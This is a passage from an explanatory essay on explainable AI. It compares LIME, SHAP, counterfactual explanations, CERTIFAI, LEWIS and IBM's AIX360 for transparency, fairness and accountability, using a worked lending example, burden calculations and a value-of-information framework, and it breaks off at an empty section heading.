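# Can one explanation method serve transparency, fairness and accountability?

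## What the three purposes ask of an explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science concerned with making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Banks, hospitals, employers and courts use machine-learning models to score loan applicants, patients, job candidates and defendants, and many of these models are too complicated for anyone to read. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) trace work on explainability back to the rule-based expert systems of the 1970s, though the three methods described below date from 2016 and 2017.

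People often want explanations for transparency, fairness or accountability. An explanation serves transparency if it helps someone understand a model or one of its decisions. It serves fairness if it helps show whether a model disadvantages people because of a trait such as race or sex. It serves accountability if it helps people find a model's faults and make its operator answer for them. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) observe in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that legal discussion often treats the same technical tools as a way to achieve all three. Whether that can work depends on what each purpose requires, and these requirements differ considerably.

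### Black boxes and explainers

A black-box model is one that people can query for outputs but whose workings they cannot follow, because the owner keeps them secret or because they are too complex for any human to understand. Sokol and Flach argue that opacity comes in degrees and depends on who is looking. For example, a bank's secret scoring formula may be clear to the bank's engineers, while a large neural network is opaque to everyone.

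An explainer is a method that produces explanations of a model or of its individual predictions. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, describe an explanation as an interface between people and a decision maker that must be both an accurate stand-in for the decision maker and comprehensible. These requirements conflict. For example, a complete printout of a model's numbers is perfectly accurate, but most readers would learn nothing from it. How closely an explanation matches what the model does is usually called its fidelity.

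Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. Neither can stand in for the other, because a feature that matters a great deal across all applicants may be irrelevant to a particular applicant, and vice versa. Local methods are far more common for complex models, according to *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021). This matters because some of the questions people put to explainers are about whole populations.

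### Three explainers and one loan

Suppose a lender gives each applicant a score equal to their income in thousands, plus 10 points for living in a favoured postcode, and approves anyone who reaches 50. An applicant who earns 42 thousand and lives outside the favoured postcode scores 42, so the lender rejects them. The applicant cannot see the rule. Real models have dozens or hundreds of inputs, but a rule this small makes it easy to check what an explainer leaves out.

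Two of the three explainers, LIME and SHAP, produce feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. LIME comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and works like this:

1. Take the input behind the prediction and make many altered copies of it, for instance by deleting words from a text.
2. Query the black box for its output on each copy.
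3. Give copies close to the original more weight than distant ones.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a short weighted sum, to these outputs. Its weights are the explanation.

Fitting a weighted sum in this way to the lender's score, with income and postcode as the inputs, recovers 1 point per thousand of income and 10 points for the postcode, because the score is already a weighted sum. For a more complex model, the weights would hold only for applicants similar to this one. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a model may be so irregular, even among similar applicants, that no weighted sum describes it faithfully. They suggest using the same altered copies to estimate how faithful the weighted sum is, and showing that estimate to the user.

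SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, explains the difference between the model's prediction for an applicant and its average prediction over a reference population. It reveals the applicant's features one at a time and credits each with the change it makes to the expected prediction. Since the order can affect the credits, SHAP averages them over all possible orders. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide winnings among cooperating players.

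If the lender's applicants have an average income of 42, half of them live in the favoured postcode, and income and postcode are unrelated, the average score is 42 plus 5, or 47. Revealing this applicant's income first leaves the expected score at 47, because the income is average. Revealing the postcode next lowers it to 42. The other order gives the same credits, so SHAP assigns income 0 and postcode −5. For any model that is a weighted sum of independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, which is 1 × (42 − 42) = 0 for income and 10 × (0 − 0.5) = −5 for the postcode.

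Lundberg and Lee proved that only one attribution of this additive kind meets three reasonable-sounding conditions. The attributions must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get no credit, and a feature must not lose credit when a change to the model makes it contribute more. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof assumes some rule for what the model would predict with certain features unknown, and that the choice of rule affects the result. The theorem therefore does not show that SHAP gives the one correct explanation, although people sometimes read it that way.

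A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the model's decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone whose loan application failed on an income of £30,000 and would have succeeded on £45,000. A search program looks for the input nearest to the original that produces the desired output. To measure nearness, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by the amount that feature typically varies across the data, then adding up the results. This tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only a few features.

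The refused applicant has two simple counterfactuals: earning eight thousand more would bring the score to 50, and living in the other postcode would bring it to 52. Which is closer depends on how the distance measure weighs the extra income against a house move, and the lending rule doesn't specify this. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals for this sort of reason.

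So one applicant and one two-line rule yield "1 and 10", "0 and −5", and "8 more or move". Each correctly answers a different question. Explanations also differ on real data. Bordt and colleagues ran four attribution algorithms on the prediction that one model, a boosted collection of decision trees, made for one person in a standard income dataset. An exact version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first feature, while DiCE, a counterfactual method, ranked the ninth feature highest.

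### Who asks, and for what

The three purposes contain four questions, because accountability covers two.

| Purpose | Question | Who tends to ask | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Why this output? How does the model behave? | Applicants, patients, doctors | An accurate account that the asker can follow |
| Fairness | Does the model disadvantage people because of a protected attribute, or something that stands in for it? | Affected groups, auditors, regulators | A comparison across people and groups |
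| Accountability as diagnosis | Where does the model go wrong, and what would fix it? | Developers, accident investigators | Detail about faults, tied to data or parts that someone can change |
| Accountability as answerability | Was this justified, and who answers for it? | Courts, regulators, ombudsmen | Reasons from a responsible party, open to checking against a standard |

The required scope and timing of an explanation also vary. McDermid and colleagues propose that a regulator deciding whether to approve a system needs global explanations before anyone uses it, the recipient of a prediction needs a local explanation at the time of the decision, and an investigator needs both kinds after an incident. They offer this scheme as a starting point based on their experience with developers, industry and regulators, and call for empirical work to confirm it.

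### Transparency

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Its findings suggest what makes an explanation of a decision intelligible. People ask contrastive questions about why one thing happened rather than another, and they expect one or two causes selected from many. They find statistical generalisations unsatisfying without a cause. Explaining is also social, so a good explanation takes account of what the listener already believes.

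"Earn 8 more" does well by these standards. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused the loan rather than approving it, and the counterfactual explains that contrast in three words. It may also offer recourse, a change that an affected person can make to get a better decision, although not everyone can get a 19 percent pay rise.

The SHAP output does worse. It explains why the applicant scored 42 rather than the average of 47, but the applicant didn't ask that, and a score of 47 is also below the threshold for a loan. Someone who reads "income: 0" could easily conclude that a higher income would not help, when another eight thousand would secure the loan.

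Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, compares counterfactuals with a philosophical account on which a good explanation includes a generalisation relating changes in the cause to changes in the effect. A counterfactual gives only one changed case. From "earn 8 more", the applicant cannot work out what would happen if they earned 5 more and changed address, or even learn that the address counts. LIME's weights do show the general pattern here. Together with the threshold of 50, they give the applicant the entire rule, but only because the rule is simple.

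The person asking may be an expert with a different need. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and the explainer lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what doctors know about flu and decide whether to trust the prediction, but a refused borrower has no comparable knowledge of credit scoring. Transparency therefore has no single best format, even for one model and one decision.

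### Fairness

The law in many places forbids decisions based on certain traits, called protected attributes, such as race or sex. A model that receives none of these as inputs can still discriminate if it has a proxy, another feature that carries much the same information. Guidotti and colleagues describe an early case from the 1970s and 1980s, when St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a computer program that was not given their ethnicity. The program inferred ethnicity from surnames and places of birth, and it lowered the chances of an interview for ethnic minorities and for women.

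In the lending example, the postcode is an obvious possible proxy for ethnicity, and both SHAP's −5 and the counterfactual "live in the other postcode" point to it. These are useful leads, but they do not show whether the postcode is a proxy, because that depends on who lives where. Suppose that 80 percent of one ethnic group and 20 percent of another live in the favoured postcode. Among applicants who earn 42, the lender then approves 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. If both groups were instead spread evenly across the two areas, the disparity would disappear, but the applicant's explanations would be exactly the same.

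Even when a protected attribute is among the inputs, an individual explanation can show that a decision depends on it but can't show that it doesn't. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, using data on which models tend to be biased against black students. The counterfactuals they found for black students changed the student's race, which shows that the model's treatment of those students depended on race. Those for white students left race unchanged, but a counterfactual reports only some of the dependencies, so race may still have affected their predictions. A white student reading his own explanation would have had no hint of the problem.

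Low attributions can lead to a similar error. McDermid and colleagues compared two neural networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. Both were about 87 percent accurate. An attribution method gave ethnicity, gender and age almost no importance in one network, and gave age and gender more importance in the other. The researchers warn against concluding that the first network is less biased, because keeping a model blind to protected characteristics rarely removes the risk of bias and can make it worse. They think the attributions can help a regulator ask the right questions.

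Some philosophers go further and doubt that fairness needs explanations at all. Buijsman discusses an argument by Krishnan that auditors can find and fix discrimination largely by examining outcomes and training data, even if the model remains a black box. Buijsman accepts the point but replies that statistical measures may miss some problems in practice, and that explanations could help with those. Wachter and colleagues also thought large-scale statistics were better for uncovering systematic bias, although they were proposing an explainer of their own. That seems right for the lender. Approval rates by group would reveal the disparity, and the explainer would then help to locate its source in the ten points. An explainer can contribute to the comparison itself only if someone runs it over many people and combines the results by group. For example, they could average how far each group's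 refused applicants are from approval, a distance that researchers call burden.

### Two meanings of accountability

Diagnosing an AI system's failure and assigning responsibility for it are different jobs, done by different people, but writers on AI often combine them under accountability. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) includes both in its requirement that, after a failure, it be possible to "trace its reasoning to diagnose the issue and assign responsibility".

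Diagnosing a model is the developer's job, and explainers have a good record of helping with it. Ribeiro and colleagues built a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was 94 percent accurate on posts held back from training, but LIME showed that its predictions rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection and would fail elsewhere. A developer who learns this can clean the data and train again, and a misleading explanation does little harm beyond wasting the developer's time.

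Any output that mentions the postcode would prompt a developer at the lender to examine the ten points. To find out whether they are a fault, the developer would need repayment records from both areas, which no explainer supplies.

The idea of answerability comes from political theory. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens states that transparency is not enough, because publishing information does not guarantee that any particular body will scrutinise it. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the idea to AI and finds that too many current systems are not accountable, because the people they affect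 cannot question them or impose a sanction.

Accountability requires someone to justify how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches only describe that dependence. McDermid and colleagues place the justification with the people who chose the data and trained the model, and those people are answerable for it. If an ombudsman asks the lender why a postcode is worth ten points, "postcode: −5" does not answer the question. The ombudsman needs to know who assigned the ten points, on what evidence, and whether the law allows it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists records that an operator should keep for such occasions, including the data used, the model version, the output for each input and any decisions by human staff. For the public sector, *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) proposes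 checking an agency's explanations against formal versions of the statutes that govern the decision, so that the explanations can support review and appeal.

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative contexts, such as debugging, where everyone wants the most informative explanation, from adversarial ones, such as a refused borrower contesting a bank's decision. In an adversarial context the bank chooses the explainer and its settings, and it has a reason to choose ones that leave little to contest. It can do this without lying. Suppose our lender computes SHAP against successful applicants from the applicant's own area, plausibly arguing that this compares similar people. Those applicants must all earn at least 50, and suppose they average 60. Income now gets −18 and the postcode gets 0. The arithmetic is correct, but the applicant appears to have been refused purely for low earnings,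 and the explanation no longer shows the ten points.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that local explanations of this kind are unsuitable for adversarial contexts. Their case is strongest where the operator picks the method and the recipient cannot query the model. An outside examiner with full access could repeat the calculation against other reference groups and detect the manipulation. They reply that such an examiner would do better to test the model's decisions directly, and would hardly need the explanations.

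So diagnosis and answerability can call for different explanations of the same decision. A developer can use a long, rough list of attributions and discard the noise. A borrower contesting a refusal needs a claim that the lender must answer for and that someone else can check. The applicant's two counterfactuals differ in a similar way. "Earn 8 more" is advice and gives no ground for complaint. "Live in the other postcode" is poor advice for most people, but a lawyer would want to see it. A lender that can choose which one to send therefore has good reason to send "Earn 8 more".

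## Systems built to serve several purposes at once

Wachter and colleagues argued that a single counterfactual, a short statement of what would have changed a decision, can help a person understand the decision, contest it and get a better one next time. Companies could provide such statements without revealing how their models work. Wachter and colleagues wanted them provided for favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones, which went beyond what they thought EU data protection law required. They pointed out that a counterfactual can help someone contest a decision by leading them to errors in their own data. For example, an applicant who earns £45,000 and learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough knows to dispute the income record.

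The three aims that Wachter and colleagues set for counterfactuals all serve the person who receives the decision. The researchers wrote that it was unclear how counterfactuals could also enforce fairness between groups. Their experiments tested only whether a computer could find sensible counterfactuals, and the results depended on how they measured distance. One student in their law school data had an exam score of 36, a grade average of 3.9 and a predicted first-year result slightly above the mean. They asked what would bring the prediction down to the mean. With ordinary straight-line distance, the answer was an exam score of 38.2 and a grade average of 1.2. After they rescaled each feature by its standard deviation, the answer for the same network was 32.3 and 3.8.

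### CERTIFAI

Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, extended the idea to purposes that Wachter and colleagues left out. They wanted one tool to explain a prediction, suggest how a person could change it, check whether the model is unfair to a group, and measure how easily someone could fool it. Explaining predictions and suggesting changes serve transparency, and checking for unfairness to groups serves fairness. Measuring how easily someone could fool the model is a kind of diagnosis, so it falls under accountability. No part of the system concerns answerability. In a table of earlier methods, Sharma and colleagues credit Wachter and colleagues' method with fairness as well as explainability, which is more than its inventors claimed.

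For an input x and a model f, CERTIFAI looks for the counterfactual c that solves

min d(x, c) subject to f(c) ≠ f(x),

where d measures distance. The program uses a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection:

1. Generate random inputs and keep those that get a different output from the original.
2. Give each one a fitness of 1/d(x, c), so that closer inputs are fitter, and select the fittest.
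3. Change some feature values at random, and swap some values between inputs.
4. Discard any input that no longer gets a different output, then repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.
5. Return the fittest input, or several that alter different features.

The search needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any black-box model. It may not find the nearest counterfactual, so each distance it reports is at least as large as the true one.

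Users can freeze a feature or limit it to a range. In one example from Sharma and colleagues, someone limits income to between $10,000 and $15,000, which rules out explanations that would require raising it to $900,000. Users can also change the distance measure. The default for tables combines the differences in numerical features with a count of mismatched categories. For images, it is the inverse of the structural similarity index, which estimates how alike two pictures look to people.

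### Robustness

An attacker can fool a model by making a small change to an input that alters the output. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example, and Wachter and colleagues had already noted that finding one is essentially the same calculation as finding a counterfactual. Sharma and colleagues used this connection to define a robustness score, E[d(x, c*)], the average distance between inputs and the counterfactuals c* that the search returns for them. A higher score means the model is harder to fool.

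They tested it on three image-recognition networks, using 50 images from each of 100 classes. They compared it with CLEVER, an existing robustness score that requires access to a network's internals.

| Network | CERTIFAI's score | 95% interval | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1.17 | 1.09–1.25 | 0.229 |
| MobileNet | 1.08 | 1.06–1.09 | 0.151 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.06 | 1.05–1.08 | 0.137 |

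The three networks rank in the same order on both scores, which is encouraging for a method that uses only outputs. But three networks can be ordered in only six ways, so two unrelated scores would give the same order one time in six, and the intervals for MobileNet and ResNet-50 overlap. The best-supported result is that Inception-v3 is the hardest to fool on both scores.

Sharma and colleagues also ran the search on a network that classifies handwritten digits with 99.46 percent accuracy. The counterfactual images look almost identical to the originals, yet the network assigns them to different digits. They work very well as attacks but are useless as explanations, because nobody can learn why a network classified a digit as a 7 from a change they cannot see. Wachter and colleagues had also warned about this problem, saying that a counterfactual has to describe a possible world as well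 as a nearby one.

### Explanations for people

The same problem is easier to spot in medical data. Sharma and colleagues trained a network to predict diabetes and searched for changes that would move people out of the at-risk class. Without constraints, the search lowered one person's body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1, which is not feasible, and raised another's age from 34 to 44. With constraints, it lowered their glucose instead, from 115 to 71 for the first person and from 168 to 89 for the second. The first person's drop in body mass index was numerically smaller than the drop in glucose, so making the advice feasible meant giving up the nearest counterfactual.

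Constraints on the search do not guarantee good advice. One person in an income dataset had left school in twelfth grade and worked 50 hours a week in technical support for local government. They received two suggestions for reaching the higher income class. One was to get a bachelor's degree and a managerial job, and the other was to move to the private sector and work 70 hours a week. Both satisfy the constraints, but it is far from clear that either would be realistic for this person.

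In the diabetes experiment, the network reached 99.6 percent accuracy on held-out data, which is odd because a decision tree and a support vector machine in the same paper reached only 73 and 81 percent on that dataset. This does not undermine the method, since the search would work on a poor model as well as a good one, but the examples may come from an unusual model.

Sharma and colleagues also offer developers a global explanation. They count how often each feature changes across everyone's counterfactuals and treat the most frequently changed features as the most important. Body mass index and glucose ranked highest, roughly matching the feature importances from XGBoost, a library that builds collections of decision trees. These counts also depend on the settings. If someone holds body mass index fixed because patients can't easily change it, its apparent importance falls to zero.

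### Testing one person's treatment

To check whether a model treats an individual unfairly, CERTIFAI runs the search twice, first holding a protected attribute fixed and then letting it change. Sharma and colleagues did this for 100 people a network had placed in the lower income class, and reported results for three of them. The distances here are the inverses of the fitness values.

| Attribute | Fitness when frozen | Fitness when free | Distance when frozen | Distance when free |
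|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| Gender | 0.41 | 0.62 | 2.44 | 1.61 |
| Race | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.23 |

Sharma and colleagues treat the cases where the distance fell as evidence of unfair treatment. This is reasonable, since a route to the better outcome became much shorter once race or gender could change. They also treat the unchanged 0.81 as evidence that the model was fair to that person. That inference is much weaker, as it was for the white students in the law school data, and the test cannot detect proxies. The lender from the previous section does not use ethnicity in its rule, so letting ethnicity change would make no difference to any applicant. The lender would pass the test every time, despite giving ten points for a favoured postcode.

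It is also unclear what changing someone's race means. CERTIFAI changes only one entry in a record, but if the person had been of another race, their address, schooling and income might have differed too. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) urges caution about such comparisons. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024) avoids them by holding protected characteristics fixed and asking what different starting conditions would explain a better outcome for the person. It proposes this approach for recourse as well as fairness.

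### Burden

For groups, Sharma and colleagues use the formula for the robustness score again but take the average within each group g:

Burden(g) = E_g[d(x, c*)].

Sharma and colleagues calculated burden by race for people in the income dataset who received unfavourable predictions. Burden was higher for Black people and for people in the dataset's "Other" category than for the remaining groups, so on average they would have to change more to get a favourable prediction. The researchers conclude only that the model could be unfair, and they left comparing burden with established fairness measures to later work.

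The lending example shows why that comparison matters. Suppose two ethnic groups, A and B, each have three applicants, who earn 36, 42 and 48 thousand. Everyone in group A lives in the favoured postcode, and nobody in group B does. The lender still approves scores of 50 or more. Distance is the extra income, in thousands, that an applicant would need to be approved.

| Income | Group A | Group B |
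|---|---|---|
| 36 | Scores 46, refused, needs 4 more | Scores 36, refused, needs 14 more |
| 42 | Scores 52, approved | Scores 42, refused, needs 8 more |
| 48 | Scores 58, approved | Scores 48, refused, needs 2 more |

Among refused applicants, burden is 4 for group A and 8 for group B. This detects a disparity that the test on individuals misses, but it leaves out that the lender approves two people from group A and nobody from group B. If we count approved applicants as zero, burden is 1.3 for A and 8 for B. The formula, taken literally, averages over everyone. The approved applicants are about 2 and 8 points above the threshold, so group A's average becomes 4.7. That figure counts the safety margin of successful applicants as a burden on them, which makes sense for robustness but not for fairness.

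Averaging over refused applicants alone can make a lender look fairer for refusing people. If the lender approved the group B applicant who earns 48, the two remaining refusals would be 14 and 8 away from approval. Group B would be better off, yet its burden would rise from 8 to 11. If approved applicants were counted as zero, the burden would instead fall from 8 to 7.3. Reports of burden should therefore include approval rates.

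The lender has more freedom in choosing the distance measure. If the lender treats moving house as a possible change, equivalent to earning 5 thousand more, the group B applicants need changes worth 9, 5 and 2. Their burden falls from 8 to 5.3, while group A's remains 4. Most of the disparity disappears, although the lender makes the same decisions.

### Why the settings conflict

The lender's robustness score, averaged over all six applicants, is 6.3. If the lender removed the ten points for the postcode and changed nothing else, it would refuse everyone. The distances in each group would be 14, 8 and 2, so the robustness score would rise to 8 and both groups would have a burden of 8. Both measures would improve, but two people in group A would lose their loans and nobody in group B would gain one. A large average distance means that small errors or deliberate tweaks seldom alter a decision,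 but also that refused applicants are far from approval.

Each use of CERTIFAI also calls for its own settings:

| Use | Inputs to search from | Features free to change | Suitable distance | Meaning of a large distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | All | Any that an attacker could alter | How noticeable a change is | The model is hard to fool |
| Recourse | One refused applicant | Those the applicant can alter | Effort for that applicant | Approval is hard to reach |
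| Individual fairness | One refused applicant, twice | The same, then also the protected attribute | The same in both runs | Little by itself; the drop between runs matters |
| Burden | Refused applicants in each group | The same for every group | One scale for everyone | Worrying if much larger for one group |

Recourse and burden are the hardest to reconcile. Good personal advice accounts for what a particular applicant can manage, and CERTIFAI lets people set their own limits. But averaging these personalised distances mixes the model's behaviour with differences in people's circumstances and in how they filled in the form. An auditor would have to rerun the search with the same settings for everyone, so the explanations sent to applicants cannot simply be reused as audit data.

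Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Explain it in the Same Way!*, show that an explainer can treat groups more equally by giving them harder advice. They worried that an explainer might give one group harder advice than another, so they changed the explainer but not the model. For each new explanation, their program picks a cost, meaning how hard the advice is to follow, at random from those of the group with costlier counterfactuals, and looks for a counterfactual with a similar cost. On data about American communities, grouped by race, the gap between the groups' median costs for a decision tree fell from 0.46 (1.52 and 1.06) to 0.09 (1.61 and 1.52), mainly because the group with lower costs got harder advice. In the version that starts from closest counterfactuals, costs rose for both groups in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

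At our lender, such an explainer might tell the refused applicant in group A to earn 8 more, which would work, although 4 would be enough. Anyone who calculated burden from these explanations would find that the disparity had largely disappeared, even though the lender still refused the same people.

Stability is another competing demand. In *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) point out that two similar applicants can get very different closest counterfactuals. They recommend counterfactuals that resemble real data, though these are often farther from the applicant.

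### LEWIS

Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, made a later attempt at a single framework. They named their system LEWIS, after the philosopher David Lewis, and wanted it to help people judge whether a model's rules are justifiable as well as to provide recourse. They replaced distances with probabilities about causes. For a feature with a favourable value x and a less favourable value x′, the two main scores are:

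- Sufficiency: among refused people who have x′, the probability that x would have led to approval.
- Necessity: among approved people who have x, the probability that x′ would have led to refusal.

Three of our six applicants live outside the favoured postcode and were refused. Those earning 42 and 48 would be approved if they lived inside it, so the postcode's sufficiency is 2/3. Both approved applicants live inside it and would be refused if they lived outside, so its necessity is 1. An auditor can learn much more about the ten points from these figures than from "postcode: −5".

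LEWIS can calculate the scores for the whole population, for a subgroup or for one person. In an example from German credit data, a refused applicant called Maeve would have had a 28 percent chance of approval if her loan had been for furniture. To recommend recourse, LEWIS searches for the easiest changes with a high enough sufficiency score, using only features the applicant can alter.

LEWIS improves on CERTIFAI mainly in how it handles proxies. It uses a causal diagram, in which arrows show which variables affect which others. If an analyst draws an arrow from ethnicity to postcode, and ethnicity completely determines where our applicants live, ethnicity gets the same scores as postcode, 2/3 and 1. If the analyst leaves the arrow out, both of ethnicity's scores are 0 and the lender appears to treat ethnicity as irrelevant. The scores are therefore reliable only if the diagram is correct,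 and the two sides in a dispute may well draw different diagrams.

Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that LEWIS needs a causal diagram and representative data. Without a diagram, LEWIS assumes that no hidden factor influences both the feature and the decision, and that a more favourable value never hurts. If those assumptions fail, the scores measure only correlation. *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery* (2024) uses LEWIS's scores for credit rating and estimates the diagram from data with causal discovery methods.

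In one test, Galhotra and colleagues examined COMPAS, software that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They found that additional prior offences worsened the scores of Black defendants more, while having fewer prior offences helped white defendants more. The finding is useful evidence about fairness, but they generated no recourse from it because defendants can't change their past crimes.

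### A different explainer for each user

Arya, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM (2019) took the opposite approach to CERTIFAI, arguing in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* that no single explanation method always works best. They released AI Explainability 360 (AIX360), an open-source toolkit with eight explainers, along with a short series of questions for choosing between them. The questions include whether the user wants to understand the data or the model, and whether they want an explanation of one prediction or of the whole model.

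Arya and colleagues illustrate the choice with a bank. A loan officer who wants to check an approval uses ProtoDash, which finds similar applicants whom the bank also approved. A refused applicant gets a contrastive explanation, which identifies the few features that are enough for the refusal and those that must be absent for it to stand. An executive who wants to know whether the model is generally sensible gets a simpler model that approximates it. If past loan officers wrote down their reasons, another method can learn to give reasons in the same terms.

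These matches are plausible, but Arya and colleagues support them with arguments and examples, and don't compare how well officers or applicants do with each explainer. The loan officer's explanation can also fail to reveal unequal treatment. At our lender, an officer checking the approval of someone who earns 42 in the favoured postcode would see similar applicants from the same area, all approved. Nothing would prompt the officer to ask what happens to people who earn 42 elsewhere. Arya and colleagues mention regulators, who want to know whether the whole system complies with the law, but none of the eight explainers compares groups.

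Arya and colleagues describe the choice of method as if each user made it, but they note that a data scientist would more commonly make it with the user's needs in mind. In a dispute, the bank would therefore make the choice, which is the problem Bordt and colleagues raised. The applicant could not easily check the result either, since the toolkit's contrastive method generally needs access to the model's internals.

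CERTIFAI and AIX360 are more alike than their papers' titles suggest, because both give different users different explanations. CERTIFAI gives an applicant a list of changes, an auditor a comparison of groups and a developer a robustness score, but it produces all three with the same search program. This saves work, which appealed to Sharma and colleagues partly because they found separate methods cumbersome to manage. But a badly chosen distance measure can then make all three outputs unreliable.

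### What a demonstration can prove

Sharma and colleagues needed only a few working examples to show that one search can produce the right kind of output for each of their purposes. Showing that the outputs are any good requires a test that the method could fail. The comparison with CLEVER was such a test, because the two scores might have ranked the networks differently. The calculation of burden by race did not test the method, because Sharma and colleagues had no independent measure of the model's unfairness to compare it with, so any averages would have looked like a finding.

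In a harder test, Galhotra and colleagues ran LEWIS on 10,000 artificial credit records generated from equations they had written, so they knew the true scores. LEWIS's estimates came close to them. SHAP gave age and sex values near zero, although both affected the credit score through account status and savings. This makes SHAP a poor tool for finding indirect discrimination, though it may still be right about which inputs the model used directly. Galhotra and colleagues also generated recourse for 1,000 refused applicants, and every recommendation had at least the required 90 percent chance of success with the least possible effort from the applicant. When they broke the assumption that a better input value never worsens the outcome, the errors stayed below 5 percent as long as the violation was modest.

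These tests used a known causal diagram, which real lenders and auditors don't have. On real datasets, where nobody knows the true scores, Galhotra and colleagues could only check whether the results agreed with intuition and earlier studies. Neither they nor Sharma and colleagues gave the explanations to applicants, loan officers or auditors, so we can't tell from their experiments whether Maeve would understand her 28 percent or make a better application because of it.

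## Mathematical results on what one explanation can support

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes judging every explanation by how much it could improve a specified decision, such as what to change in a loan application. With this framework, researchers can work out the most an explanation could achieve before they test it on people. The framework also defines exactly what it means for one explanation to be better than another for every purpose, which is a very demanding condition. Other theorems, particularly about attributions and counterfactuals, identify requirements that no single explanation can always meet at once.

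### What an explanation is worth

Guo and colleagues describe a decision task by the actions a person can choose, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a utility u(a, s) that scores each action a in each state s. In their main example, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. Performing one has a utility of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, while not performing one has a fixed utility ε between 0 and 1. The doctor should therefore perform the biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above ε.

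A signal is anything the doctor sees before acting, such as an X-ray, a model's risk score or an explanation of that score. The best average utility that anyone could achieve with a signal V is

R(V) = E_v[ max_a E[u(a, s) | V = v] ].

R(V) is the average payoff when a decision-maker works out how likely each state is for each value of the signal V and chooses the best action for that value. Without a signal, the highest average payoff is R(∅) = max_a E[u(a, s)]. The value of information is the difference, R(V) − R(∅).

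Suppose ε is 0.5 and 30 percent of patients have the disease. Doing a biopsy on everyone gives an average utility of 0.3 and doing none gives 0.5, so R(∅) is 0.5. Suppose also that 40 percent of X-rays show a shadow, and that 60 percent of patients with a shadow have the disease, compared with 10 percent of the rest. Doing a biopsy only on patients with a shadow gives an average utility of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.54, so the X-ray raises average utility by 0.04.

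Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has the X-ray and the model's prediction. An ideal reasoner knows how often every combination of signals and states occurs and always picks the best action. The explainer computes its output z from the X-ray x and the prediction ŷ, so P(s | x, ŷ, z) = P(s | x, ŷ), where s is the patient's disease state. The explanation therefore changes neither the probability of disease nor the best action. For the same reason, the prediction itself adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who has all of the model's inputs.

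Real doctors miss things in X-rays, and in this setting an explanation can help only by making those things easier to find. Guo and colleagues therefore take R(X) − R(∅), the value of everything in the input, as the most that any explanation could contribute. This limit is the same for every explainer, so if it is small, there is little point in building one for that decision.

They estimated it for the biopsy decision from two public collections of hospital records and chest X-rays. With ε at 0.5, it was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the utility available without any signal. They then estimated how much each of four explanations would be worth to an ideal reasoner who saw the explanation but not the X-ray. Two of the explanations showed a similar patient, one with the same prediction and one with a different prediction. These were worth more than LIME or SHAP, but all four were worth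 far less than the X-ray, so a doctor would still have to get most of the useful information from the image.

No two X-rays are identical, so a reasoner who had memorised the data would appear to diagnose every patient perfectly. Guo and colleagues avoided this by grouping similar images, so their estimates depend on the grouping. They also warn that the ranking of explainers may not match how much each one helps real doctors, which only experiments with people can measure. For example, an explanation that reveals little about the disease might still help by warning the doctor that the model is unreliable.

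### When the model is the unknown

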